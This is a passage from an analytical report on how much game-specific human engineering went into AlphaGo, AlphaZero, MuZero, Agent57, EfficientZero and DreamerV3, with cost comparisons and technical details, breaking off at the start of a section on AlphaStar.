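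Supporters of general methods can be equally flexible. They can dismiss any success that relied on hand-engineering as temporary, since the bitter lesson sets no date by which general methods must win, and they can explain any narrow game-playing system by saying that its developers didn't try to build a broad one.

### How per-game cost should behave

If general methods make specialised development unnecessary, the need for recorded human games and expert advice should disappear first, followed by the need for game-specific changes to the algorithm or network architecture. Once computing is cheap enough, programs with less built-in knowledge should also be stronger than the ones they replace. Each game would still need a simulator or a set of rules, an interface and a training run, but these inputs should also shrink as methods improve.

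The services reading also predicts that development effort per game will fall, so the two readings can be distinguished only by the source of the savings. If the savings come from better development tools, each new player still starts from nothing, and ten games at 10 months each take 100 months. A system that carried its skills from one game to the next would need less work for each later game. If the first game took 10 months and each later game took 80% as long as the one before, ten games would take about 45 months, and the total would never pass 50 months however many games followed.

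Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving an unfamiliar game to two versions of a system with the same tools, one that had already learned other games and one that had not. If the experienced version reached expert strength with much less data and human help, and its advantage grew with each game it had learned, the case against building a separate player for each game would be strong.

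The general-methods reading would be weaker if each new kind of game kept requiring new algorithms or a lot of expert knowledge even as computing became far cheaper. This test needs a set period, and the 20 years between Deep Blue and AlphaZero are a natural choice. The reading would also be weaker if experience of other games regularly failed to speed up learning, as happened with the laser-tag levels in the Distral experiments. In that case, Sutton could still be right that general methods beat hand-built knowledge, but developers would keep using those methods to make one narrow player at a time.

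## How much of AlphaGo and AlphaZero was specific to Go

DeepMind built AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero within a few years, and each used less knowledge of Go than the one before. It published what went into all three, so we can follow each kind of per-game effort from one system to the next. AlphaZero matters most because it also played chess and shogi, which begins to show how much of the total effort was shared across games.

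### How the team built AlphaGo

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes four trained parts and a search that combined them. Twelve of its 20 authors worked on the neural networks and eight on the search, with some doing both.

The first part was a policy network trained to imitate human players. Training used positions from 160,000 games by strong players on an online Go server and took three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). On positions it had not seen, the network picked the human player's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group.

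AlphaGo's policy network received each position as 48 planes, which are 19-by-19 grids with one number for each point on the board. Three planes marked the player's stones, the opponent's stones and the empty points, and eight recorded how recently each move had been played. Another 35 held the results of calculations that a Go player would make. Some of these counted a group's liberties, the empty points next to it that keep it from being captured. Two showed whether a move would win or escape a ladder, a chase that can run across the whole board.

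The team measured how much these inputs helped by giving some versions of the network fewer planes and having each play against the standard version, with both using AlphaGo's search. A network that saw only the stones won 15% of its games. Adding the history of moves raised this to 34%. The standard network, with all 48 planes, would win 50% against itself. The calculated features therefore made AlphaGo clearly stronger, but the network could learn much of what they contained without them.

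The second part, the rollout policy, was a much cruder move predictor. A rollout is a fast game played from a position to its end to see who wins. The policy network took three milliseconds to choose a move, which was too slow for this. The rollout policy took two microseconds because it only checked for small patterns of stones, of which it had more than 100,000, and a few hand-made features, such as whether a move saves stones from capture. Training on eight million positions from a second Go server set the weight of each pattern, and the rollout policy then predicted the human player's move 24% of the time.

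For the third part, the team copied the policy network and improved the copy by having it play against its own earlier versions. After a day and about 1.3 million games, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. Yet AlphaGo's search worked better with the original. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while the self-play network had settled on a single best one. AlphaGo therefore still relied on what the original had learned from human games to decide which moves to examine in its matches.

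The fourth part was the value network. The team first trained it on the human games, but it memorized them instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result. Its error was 0.19 on positions it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. The team then used the improved policy network to play 30 million games and took one position from each. After a week of training on those positions, the error was 0.226 on positions the network had seen and 0.234 on new ones. Even in Go, which has large online archives, human records were not enough to train this part.

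The search followed the scoring rule described earlier, but it rated each new position in two ways and combined the results:

value = (1 − m) × v + m × z

Here v is the value network's estimate, z is the result of one rollout (+1 for a win and −1 for a loss), and m sets how much each counts. AlphaGo used m = 0.5. If the network rated a position at 0.4 and the rollout ended in a loss, the combined value was −0.3.

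The team also removed one part at a time and measured the resulting playing strength on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
| Without the policy network | 2,077 |

In 2016, AlphaGo still relied heavily on its rollouts, the component with the most hand-made Go knowledge. Removing them weakened the program more than removing the value network did.

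AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 GPUs. The version that beat Lee Sedol five months later had larger networks and ran on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks. AlphaGo was specialized even within Go. Its value network assumed that the second player received 7.5 points as compensation for moving second, and the team chose the rules for its handicap games to fit that assumption.

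### What AlphaGo Zero removed and kept

AlphaGo Zero, the system Yudkowsky and Hanson argued over, didn't use the human games, the calculated features or the rollouts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes its single network, which had 17 input planes instead of 48. Sixteen showed each side's stones over the last eight positions, and one showed whose turn it was. The network needed some history because the rules of Go forbid certain repetitions.

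AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and trained for three days, over 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol, which had taken months to train. After 72 hours it played that version under the same conditions as the Lee Sedol match in Seoul and won 100–0, using four TPUs while the older version used 48.

Two comparisons help show how much the human games had mattered. In the first, the team trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. The second was with AlphaGo Master, which used AlphaGo Zero's algorithm and network design but started from human games and kept the old features and rollouts. Master had won 60–0 against top professionals online, but a larger AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 after 40 days of training.

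These results are strong evidence that a Go program did not need human knowledge to become superhuman. They are weaker evidence that human knowledge held Master back, because a single match cannot separate the effects of human games, features, rollouts and length of training. Satinder Singh, a computer scientist outside the project, told Quanta Magazine in *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* that a system that learns to imitate people can do no better than imitate them. His point applies to systems that only imitate, whereas the original AlphaGo had already gone beyond its human examples by adding self-play and search.

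Some of the improvement came from research that had nothing to do with Go. The new network was a residual network, a design from image recognition in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. In a separate test, this design added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Other researchers had already developed the residual design, which belongs in F, the shared cost.

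Silver and colleagues list the knowledge that AlphaGo Zero still used, and say that it would have to be replaced before the system could learn another game of the same type:

- the rules, including the legal moves in each position and when a game ends
- a scoring method that a program can apply to any final position
- the 19-by-19 grid, which the shape of the network matched
- the symmetry of the board, which stays the same game when rotated or reflected

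Go's symmetry let the team turn each position into eight training examples. They also tuned the search settings by testing them on Go. This Go-specific work is easy to miss because it adds no visible Go knowledge to the program.

Leaving out human knowledge made some things harder to learn. Beginners learn about ladders early, and AlphaGo received the result of each ladder as an input, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training. This delay was acceptable because AlphaGo Zero could easily play millions of practice games.

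Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that removing the hand-made features, the second network and the rollouts had made AlphaGo Zero more general. That was plausible, but the system had still played only Go.

### What changed for chess and shogi

About two months later, DeepMind reported AlphaZero's results on two more games, chess and shogi. AlphaZero did not use symmetry, because chess and shogi lack the symmetry of Go. Pawns, for example, move only forward. It also predicted the expected result instead of the chance of winning, to allow for draws. AlphaZero generated its practice games with the latest version of the player, whereas AlphaGo Zero had used the best version so far and replaced it only when a new one won at least 55% of the games in a test match.

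*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, is the final account of AlphaZero. The system used the same algorithm and network architecture, and nearly all the same settings, for the three games. The two exceptions were the schedule for reducing the size of the training adjustments and the amount of random noise that makes self-play try unusual moves, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

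The same network design worked for both Go and chess, although it had looked specific to Go. The network applies the same small filters everywhere on the board, which suits Go because its rules are the same at every point and depend on neighbouring stones. Chess is a less natural fit because a pawn can advance two squares only from its starting row, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move.

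In chess, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, a champion program, winning 155, losing six and drawing the rest. In shogi, it won 91% of its games against the champion program Elmo. Making the method more general did not weaken it at Go, where AlphaZero won 61% of its games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, even though AlphaGo Zero had used symmetry to get eight times as much training data.

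The developers of Stockfish, the best chess program of the time, had given it hand-made measures of features such as king safety and pawn structure, rules for which lines to search more deeply, a book of openings and a table of perfect play for endings with few pieces. AlphaZero beat Stockfish without any of these, although Silver and colleagues say in the preprint that some of them would probably have made AlphaZero stronger still.

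### Encoding a chess move

The main things people still had to write for each game were the rules and the encodings. In Go, a move is a point on the board or a pass, so a list of 362 possible moves is enough. Chess moves are harder to encode, because each involves a piece, a direction and a distance, and sometimes a promotion, when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece.

The team described each chess move by the square where the piece starts and one of 73 ways to move from there:

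- 56 are moves in a straight line, made up of eight compass directions and seven distances. These cover queens, rooks, bishops, kings and most pawn moves.
- Eight are the L-shaped moves of a knight.
- Nine are promotions to a knight, bishop or rook. The pawn can go straight ahead or capture to either side, which gives three movements for each of the three pieces.

With 64 starting squares and 73 types of movement, there are 64 × 73 = 4,672 possible outputs. To move the pawn from e2 to e4, the program uses the starting square e2 and the movement "north, two squares". A pawn that goes from e7 to e8 uses "north, one square" and automatically becomes a queen. To promote it to a knight instead, the program must use one of the nine special promotions. The encoding doesn't need to name the piece that moves, because the position already shows what stands on the starting square.

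Most of the 4,672 outputs represent illegal moves in any position. White has only 20 legal moves at the start of a game, so the program sets the other 4,652 probabilities to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one. If the legal moves had a total probability of 0.8, the program would divide each move's probability by 0.8. This step uses the exact rules of chess, which people supplied.

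The position also needed its own encoding. For chess the team used 119 planes. Fourteen describe each of the last eight positions. Of these, each side has six, one for each type of piece, and the other two count repetitions. The remaining seven planes cover whose turn it is, the number of moves played, castling rights and progress towards a draw under the 50-move rule. Shogi needed 362 planes and 11,259 possible moves, partly because players can put captured pieces back on the board.

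These encodings required knowledge of the rules but contained no information about good play. They also did not need sophisticated design. When the team replaced the structured encodings of chess and shogi moves with a simple list, as in Go, training was slightly slower and the final strength was almost the same. Writing the list still took work, but much less than designing Stockfish's measures of king safety. A competent programmer with a rulebook could probably do it in days, though DeepMind did not publish how long it took.

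### The cost of each training run

AlphaZero used a separate network for each game, trained from scratch, so nothing learned in Go carried over to chess. Each training run used 5,000 TPUs to generate self-play games and 16 newer TPUs to update the network.

| Game | Training time | Chip-days for practice games |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 1,875 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 2,500 |
| Go | 13 days | 65,000 |

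The last column multiplies 5,000 chips by the training time. The preprint gave the same times for chess and shogi but only 34 hours for Go, or about 7,100 chip-days. DeepMind's later web page *AlphaZero and MuZero* uses the 13-day figure. On either figure, Go took the most computation of the three, and the amount varied widely between games even though the method was nearly identical.

For comparison, the original AlphaGo trained its networks on 50 GPUs for about 29 days, or 1,450 chip-days. The comparison is rough because the chips were different and this figure may leave out the computing used to play the 30 million games for the value network. Still, DeepMind clearly didn't reduce computing when it reduced human knowledge. It replaced expert games and hand-made features with a very large amount of self-play, much as Sutton recommends in "The Bitter Lesson".

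### The five kinds of effort compared

| Kind of effort | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | 20 authors | 17 authors | 13 authors for three games |
| Algorithm and architecture | Four trained parts, search with rollouts | One network, simpler search, settings tuned on Go | Same design for all three games, two settings adjusted |
| Interface | 48 planes, many of them calculated | 17 planes | 17 planes for Go, 119 for chess, 362 for shogi, and a move encoding for each |
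| Human data and game knowledge | Millions of expert positions, hand-made patterns, rules, symmetry | Rules, scoring, symmetry | Rules, typical number of legal moves, maximum game length |
| Computing and training infrastructure | 50 GPUs for about a month, up to 176 GPUs in matches | 3 or 40 days of training, 4 TPUs in matches | More than 5,000 TPUs for 9 hours to 13 days per game, 4 TPUs in matches |

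Between AlphaGo and AlphaZero, the use of human data and game knowledge fell the most, from millions of expert moves to little more than the rules. The need for game-specific algorithms almost disappeared. Matches also required much less hardware, which makes it easier to run a finished player as a service. The interface became simpler for Go, but each new game still needed its own interface and a full training run.

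The number of authors is a poor measure of labour because it doesn't reflect how long people worked or what they had learned from earlier projects. Twelve of the AlphaZero paper's 13 authors had also co-written at least one of the two Go papers, so they already had the experience and much of the method. The author count therefore doesn't measure the labour needed to add chess and shogi, and it would be wrong to assume that a new team could have built AlphaZero without the earlier work.

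AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero fit the pattern of Laboratory X. Most of the skilled work on AlphaGo Zero turned out to belong to F in the earlier sum. The two months between its announcement and AlphaZero's also suggest that c was small for chess and shogi, although the projects probably overlapped.

### Games of one kind

In Go, chess and shogi, two players take turns, see the whole board and know the exact rules. AlphaZero relied on all of these features. A single value could describe a position for both sides because one player's gain was the other's loss. The network could evaluate a position from the board and its recent history because nothing was hidden. Silver and colleagues had written that their approach applied most directly to games of this type.

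Chess and shogi are therefore a real but limited test of whether the method transfers. They differ from Go in their pieces, their moves and the possibility of a draw, and champion programs had needed decades of specialist work to play them well. But like Go, they are played on a small grid, and a computer can simulate them quickly and perfectly. The results are therefore little help in estimating how much work a game with hidden cards or a continuous battlefield would require.

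Plaat distinguishes the challenge of Go, which is mainly its huge number of positions, from that of general game playing, where a program must play a game whose rules it does not know beforehand. AlphaZero met the challenge of large numbers of positions in chess, shogi and Go, but people still had to write the rules and encodings for each new game and start the training. Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero a step towards a system that can learn any game, which is fair if "system" means both the method and the people who apply it.

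The Go-specific parts disappeared in the order that the general-methods reading predicts. Human games and expert features went first, then nearly all the per-game changes to the algorithm. But each new game needed less engineering because the development tool had improved, not because a player carried its skills over from the previous game.

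## What MuZero and later general algorithms still needed for each game

AlphaZero could look ahead only because people had written the rules of Go, chess and shogi into its search. DeepMind's next general method, MuZero, looks ahead without those rules by learning to predict the consequences of its moves (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). DeepMind tested it on the same three board games and on 57 Atari 2600 games. Rules and encodings were most of the per-game human work left in AlphaZero, so MuZero is a good test of how much of that work can be removed.

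### The learned model

In AlphaZero's search, the rules did three jobs. They gave the position after each move, listed the legal moves there and showed when the game was over. MuZero replaces all three with a learned model, which consists of three neural networks:

- The representation function, h, converts recent observations, such as board positions or screens, into a hidden state. This is a block of numbers that stands for the current situation.
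- The dynamics function, g, takes a hidden state and a possible action. It outputs the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction function, f, takes a hidden state and outputs a probability for each action and a value, much as AlphaZero's network does for a real position.

The search starts from the hidden state that h produces and applies g each time it tries another action, so it doesn't have to run the game to predict what that action would do.

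### One move in Ms. Pac-Man

In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the player steers through a maze, eats dots for points and avoids ghosts. The game software gives MuZero the last 32 screens and the last 32 joystick actions. The representation function compresses them into a hidden state of 256 grids, each six by six. The prediction function then uses this state to give "left" a probability of, say, 0.5 and estimate that the situation is worth 200 points (both numbers are invented).

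The first simulation tries "left". The dynamics function predicts a reward of 10 points for eating a dot and a new hidden state, which the prediction function values at 205. MuZero multiplies later rewards by 0.997 for each step of delay, so its first estimate for "left" is 10 + 0.997 × 205 = 214.4. Another simulation goes left and then up. MuZero predicts no reward for the second step and a value of 210 after it, which gives 10 + 0.997² × 210 = 218.7. The average for "left" is now 216.6.

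AlphaZero's scoring rule suits values between −1 and +1, and an average of 216.6 would far outweigh the part of the score that depends on the policy. Programmers could divide by the highest possible game score, but they would need to know it for every game. MuZero removes this small piece of per-game work by using the lowest and highest values in the current search tree to rescale each average to between 0 and 1. If those values are 180 and 230, 216.6 becomes (216.6 − 180)/(230 − 180), or about 0.73.

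After 50 simulations, MuZero picks an action according to how often the search visited each one. The game repeats that action for four frames and returns the new screens and any points.

To choose a chess move, MuZero follows the same steps, with 800 simulations and no rewards before the end of the game. The game software lists the legal moves in the current position, and MuZero considers only those at the start of its search. Deeper in the tree it has no such list, but the network learns to give illegal moves almost no probability because they never occur in the games it trains on. The search can also continue past checkmate, so the model learns to keep predicting the same result after a game has ended.

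### The training error

To train the model, MuZero takes a stretch of a game it has already played and feeds in the actions it really took. It then compares the model's predictions with what happened, at the starting point and at each of the next five steps:

error = Σ [ L(u, r) + L(z, v) + L(π, p) ] + c × (sum of squared parameters)

Each L measures how far a prediction is from its target. The first, which is new, compares the predicted reward r with the actual reward u from the game. The other two, as in AlphaZero's training, compare the value v with a target z, and the probabilities p with π, the share of search visits each action received. The last term discourages large parameters, and c sets its strength.

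In board games, z is the final result and the reward term drops out. Atari games can last half an hour and pay points along the way, so MuZero uses the rewards from the next ten steps and then an estimate:

z = u₁ + γu₂ + ... + γ⁹u₁₀ + γ¹⁰ν

Here γ is the discount of 0.997, and ν is the value that the search found ten steps later.

None of these terms compares the hidden state with a real board or screen, so the model doesn't have to reproduce scenery that has no effect on play. *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) notes that knowing an umbrella keeps you dry is more useful than modeling the pattern of raindrops. But the model fits only one goal. A model that predicted whole screens could also help a player rewarded for avoiding the dots, while MuZero's values and policies apply only to the reward it trained on.

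### Results in four kinds of game

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. In Go it was slightly stronger than AlphaZero, although its network did less computation for each position in the search. For each board game, DeepMind used 1,000 TPUs for self-play and 16 for training.

For Atari, researchers usually express results as a human-normalized score:

score = (player − random) / (human − random)

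A player that presses buttons at random scores 0%, and one that matches a human tester scores 100%. MuZero's median score over the 57 games was 2,041%, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier method. Training took 40 TPUs 12 hours per game, or 20 chip-days, for a total of 1,140 chip-days. Each player also saw 20 billion frames of its game, more than ten years of continuous play.

MuZero scored below the human testers in six games, which the median does not show. It ran unchanged on Montezuma's Revenge, Skiing and Solaris but did not learn to play them. It got no points in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must carry out a long series of actions before earning any, and did worse than random play in Skiing and Solaris.

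Results also varied between identical training runs. The supplement to the journal version, *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*, reports ten runs on Q\*bert with an average final score of about 237,000 and a standard deviation of about 193,000. The main results list 72,276 for the same game. A developer who wanted a strong Q\*bert player might have to pay for several runs and keep the best.

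### What people still supplied

| Input | Go, chess and shogi | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Software that runs the game | A separate program for each game | One package for all 57 games |
| Network | Trained from scratch for each game | Trained from scratch for each game |
| Observations | Last 8 positions in Go and shogi, last 100 in chess | Last 32 screens and actions |
| Encoding of an action for the dynamics function | 1 plane in Go, 8 in chess, 11 in shogi | One format for 18 joystick actions |
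| Legal moves | Listed for the current position only | A fixed set of joystick actions |
| Reward and discount | Final result, no discount | Game score, discount of 0.997 |
| Simulations per move | 800 | 50 |
| Chips for each training run | 1,016 | 40 |

MuZero's chess input shows how knowledge of the rules can enter indirectly. A chess player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. AlphaZero's input covered eight positions and included a counter for this rule. For MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues extended the input to 100 positions so that the network could predict draws correctly. They used their knowledge of the rule to choose the input, although they did not give MuZero the rule itself.

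For each board game, MuZero played all its training games in software that contained the full rules, because the software had to reject illegal moves and determine the winner. Someone therefore still had to program the rules of chess, even though the search no longer used them. However, MuZero only needs software that can run a game forward from the beginning, whereas AlphaZero needs a simulator that can start from any position in its search tree. This difference would matter most for a machine or an industrial process, which can't be returned to an earlier state at will.

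In Atari, by contrast, almost everything in the table is the same for all 57 games. DeepMind used the Arcade Learning Environment, a package that another group had released in 2013. It presents every game as a stream of screens, a common set of joystick actions and a score. For each game, the package's programmers had to work out where the console's memory holds the score and how to tell that the game is over. After that, DeepMind needed little more than a training run to add another Atari game.

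### Whether MuZero learns the rules

DeepMind announced that MuZero could master games without being told their rules. This fairly describes the search, but it could suggest that MuZero works out the rules for itself. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how far MuZero's model can be trusted, using 80 players trained on three simple environments: Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout.

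First they gave the model sequences of actions and compared its predicted rewards with the real ones. The model was accurate for a step or two, but its errors grew with the length of the sequence and were larger for sequences the player was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were very inaccurate on the better play that the same player later learned. This limits how much planning can help, since a search can't find a better strategy if the model predicts that it will do poorly.

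He and colleagues then removed the learned policy's guidance, so that the search treated all actions as equally promising. They also replaced the value network with random play inside the model, to isolate the model's contribution. The search still worked when it used the real environment as its simulator, but with the learned model it did much worse in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. The policy normally hides this weakness by steering the search towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

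A player who knows the rules of chess can work out the result of any move, including one that nobody would make. MuZero's model is closer to a set of expectations about games like the ones it has played. That may be enough to win. In Go, MuZero's search did as well as a search with a perfect simulator, even with 100 times as much time per move as in training. But the policy still guided that search, and He and colleagues did not test any board games. Their results are good evidence against the claim that MuZero learns a game's rules in general, but they don't show how accurate its model of Go is.

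If MuZero had learned the actual rules of Go, it might need little new training for a larger board or a different way of scoring. A model that is reliable only for play similar to MuZero's own gives less reason to expect such reuse.

### Continuous actions, chance and hidden information

The original MuZero assumed that a player chooses from a list of actions, that each action has one definite result, and that nothing important is hidden. Researchers had to change the algorithm to drop each assumption.

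A robot arm can turn by any angle, so a search cannot list all its actions. In 2021 Thomas Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind solved this by having MuZero sample a few candidate actions and search only among those. In 2022 Ioannis Antonoglou and colleagues introduced Stochastic MuZero, which learns to predict a range of outcomes for each action. It needs this to handle chance in backgammon and the sliding-tile puzzle 2048. Later projects could reuse both changes because they were general.

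Games with hidden information required a larger change. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that MuZero does not directly address games such as poker. The value of a chess position depends only on the position, while the value of a poker bet depends on how the opponent interprets it, and therefore on how often the player would make the same bet with other cards. For example, opponents soon stop calling a player who bets only with strong hands.

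ReBeL, which Noam Brown and colleagues at Facebook presented in 2020, deals with this by searching over positions that include the probability of each hand a player might hold, given everything both players have seen. In two-player Texas hold'em there are 1,326 possible two-card hands, so a position includes 2,652 probabilities. ReBeL learned through self-play and beat a leading professional, with much less built-in poker knowledge than earlier programs.

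Student of Games, from a team led by DeepMind researchers, combined the two lines of work in a single algorithm for chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game about a hidden fugitive. It played all four well, but it was weaker than AlphaZero at chess and Go. It also needed the exact rules of each game, whereas MuZero's search did not.

Both systems have to track every possibility for what is hidden. This is feasible for 1,326 poker hands, but not for a war game in which an opponent could have placed dozens of units anywhere on a large map. A method that handles hidden information in one kind of game therefore doesn't necessarily work in others.

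### Agent57 and the hardest Atari games

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) addressed the two main causes of MuZero's failures in Atari. Some games offer no reward until the player has explored for a long time. In others, such as Skiing, the consequences of a mistake appear only at the end of the game.

Agent57, also from DeepMind, adds a bonus for novelty to the game's own reward:

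total reward = game reward + β × novelty bonus

The larger β is, the more the player seeks out unfamiliar screens, and at zero it plays only for points. The discount γ determines how much distant rewards count. With MuZero's 0.997, a reward that arrives 1,000 actions later keeps about 5% of its value. With 0.9999, the highest discount Agent57 can use, it keeps about 90%.

No single pair of values for β and γ suits every game. Agent57 learns 32 policies at once, each with its own pair, and a controller chooses among them. The controller favours the policies that have recently scored best but keeps trying the others. This automates a choice that a researcher would otherwise have to make for each game. Agent57 was the first system to beat the standard human score in all 57 games.

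Agent57 needed a lot of data to do this. Its final scores are based on 90 billion frames for each game, or about 47 years of play. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presents a successor called MEME that needs far less. With 200 million frames, MEME scored about twice as much in Asteroids as Agent57 had with 90 billion, but only a sixth as much in Alien.

Agent57's success on all 57 games is also weaker evidence than it seems that it would succeed on a new game. Its developers knew which games earlier methods had failed at, and they designed it to fix those failures. For example, they found that doubling the length of the training sequences helped in Solaris. They made no separate version for Solaris, so this counts as work on the shared method, but knowledge of particular games guided that work.

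### EfficientZero and two hours of play

In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested how well a player could do with very little experience. They allowed 100,000 actions per game, or about two hours of play, which is similar to the practice the human testers had. With this limit, MuZero's median score over 26 games was 23% of the human level. EfficientZero, their modified version of MuZero, reached a median of 109% and a mean of 194%, and beat the human testers in 14 of the games.

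They made three changes to MuZero:

- The hidden state that the dynamics function predicts must match the one that the representation function produces from the next real screen. A reward provides one number per step to learn from, but a hidden state provides hundreds.
- The model predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each step. In Pong it is easy to see that a player will miss the ball, but hard to say in exactly which frame.
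- Training recalculates the value targets from older games with the current model, because the player that produced those games was weaker.

The first change mattered most, and without it the median fell to 34%. Training took seven hours per game on four GPUs, which a small university group could afford. All three changes are general, but some other settings suited Atari in particular, such as treating the loss of a life as the end of the game during training.

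EfficientZero still learned every game from scratch. The human testers also had two hours of practice, but they already knew what balls, walls and ladders were. The comparison fairly measures experience with one game, and it also shows how much less practice a system could need if it brought knowledge from elsewhere.

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, debated whether EfficientZero was an example of sudden progress. Christiano expects steady improvement on problems many people are working on. Yudkowsky thought the result, if correct, contradicted this in an area central to general AI, where DeepMind had made a serious effort. He proposed measuring the jump by how much more data the previous best method would need to reach the same score.

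They discussed an estimate that MuZero's most data-efficient version would need about four times as much data. Christiano didn't find this surprising, since he guessed that the two previous years had brought improvements of about fourfold and twofold. Few people were working on the problem, and DeepMind had not designed MuZero for such small amounts of data. The best earlier method came from a small academic group and predicted future hidden states but did not use tree search. Combining this kind of prediction with tree search was an obvious step, though the programming was difficult.

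Yudkowsky replied that the last step to general AI might also come from an area that few people had worked on. Christiano thought this very unlikely, because anything close to general AI would attract far more investment than even the language models of 2021 did.

Christiano had the better argument about EfficientZero, since a fourfold gain in a neglected area fits his view well. But a small team did greatly reduce the data needed per game with a few changes to a published method, and one case cannot show how often this will happen in more important areas. Christiano also said that learning all 57 Atari games jointly would be a more interesting problem than learning one very quickly. He was right about this for the question of per-game effort, because joint learning would show whether learning one game helps with another.

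### One configuration for 150 tasks

A method can be general in principle and still need an expert to adjust its settings for each new use. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which describes the DreamerV2 algorithm, recommends searching over three settings for each new task. With four values for each of two settings and two for the third, there are 32 combinations, each of which takes a training run to test.

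*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, an algorithm intended to make this search unnecessary. DreamerV3 learns a model that can reconstruct what the player sees. A second network, the actor, trains on sequences that the model generates. During play, the actor chooses its actions without search.

Much of the usual adjustment is needed because rewards differ so much in size. One game may pay a single point and another may pay thousands, so a training step that suits one can be hopeless for the other. DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with this function:

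symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

A reward of 1 becomes 0.69 and a reward of 1,000 becomes 6.91, so a thousandfold difference shrinks to about tenfold. DreamerV3 also scales down large total rewards before it trains the actor, but it leaves small ones unchanged because magnifying them would mostly magnify noise in games where rewards are rare.

DreamerV3 beat specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, including robot control, Atari games and 3D mazes, using the same settings throughout. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples or a planned series of lessons. This is strong evidence that expert tuning is often avoidable. Still, people had designed the Minecraft reward, which gave the player a point for each of 12 items on the way to a diamond, starting with a log, and so marked out much of the route. The tasks also included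 no two-player board games or poker.

Later users of DreamerV3 still chose some settings for each domain. *DreamSmooth* (2023) lists its DreamerV3 settings for six sets of tasks, which differ in model size, the amount of training per step of experience (the training ratio) and how many times each action repeats. It used a small model with a training ratio of 1,024 for Atari, and an extra-large model with a ratio of 64 for Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft. These choices are mostly about how much computing to use, and they are easier than the search that DreamerV2 required.

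*Flying on Imagination* (2026) applies the same approach to four-rotor drones. The researchers first compared several network sizes and other settings for the new domain, then found that one configuration worked in all of their flight environments without further tuning.

### Where the per-game effort went

In most of these cases, the expensive human work came with a new kind of task. The earlier sum for the total cost of n games had only a shared cost and a cost for each game. It needs a middle term:

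total = F + (k₁ + ... + kₘ) + (c₁ + ... + cₙ)

Each k is the work of adapting the method to one of m classes of game, such as games with dice or games that share the Atari interface. Suppose that F is 60 months of skilled work, each k is 12 months and each c is half a month. If 57 games all belong to one class, they take 60 + 12 + 28.5 = 100.5 months. If every game is in a class of its own, they take 60 + 684 + 28.5 = 772.5 months. MuZero's 57 Atari games are much closer to the first case because the work of connecting a player to each one is nearly identical, even though the games themselves are varied.

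MuZero reduced human work to almost nothing for games in a class like this. For other games, it shifted the work to building software that can run the game millions of times, choosing what the player sees and which actions it can take, and defining a reward. Defining a reward is easy in chess because the rules determine who has won. It is harder in Minecraft, which has no final score, and it would be harder still for a task whose goal people can't state precisely.

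Each side of the argument was partly right about these methods. Critics of the services model expected hand-made knowledge and per-game tuning to disappear, and within a class of games both largely did. But chance, continuous actions and hidden information each required new research, and the algorithm that covered the widest range of board and card games was weaker at chess and Go than AlphaZero. The additions were reusable, so work that was part of k for one team became part of F for the next.

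The services model also predicts narrow products, and MuZero, Agent57 and EfficientZero all produced a separate player for each game. As with AlphaZero, better development tools reduced the engineering each game needed. Each of MuZero's 57 Atari players started from random parameters and took 20 chip-days to train.

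## The engineering behind AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

In StarCraft II and Dota 2, too much is hidden for the kind of search that Student of Games uses in poker. Between 2016 and 2019, DeepMind built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II and OpenAI built OpenAI Five to play Dota 2. Neither system searches through possible moves during a game.

StarCraft II and Dota 2 both run in real time, and players see only the parts of the map near their own side's units and buildings. In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and command armies for about ten minutes, until one has lost every building. Each player picks one of three races, which have different units and call for different strategies. In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend their bases for about 45 minutes, and each player controls one character, called a hero.

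### AlphaStar's interface

To play StarCraft II, a program needs a way to receive the game's state and send commands, and DeepMind could not build this alone. According to the timeline in Korzekwa (2019), *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's maker, announced their joint project in November 2016. The tools for connecting programs to the game came out in August 2017. Blizzard also released a very large set of recorded games between people.

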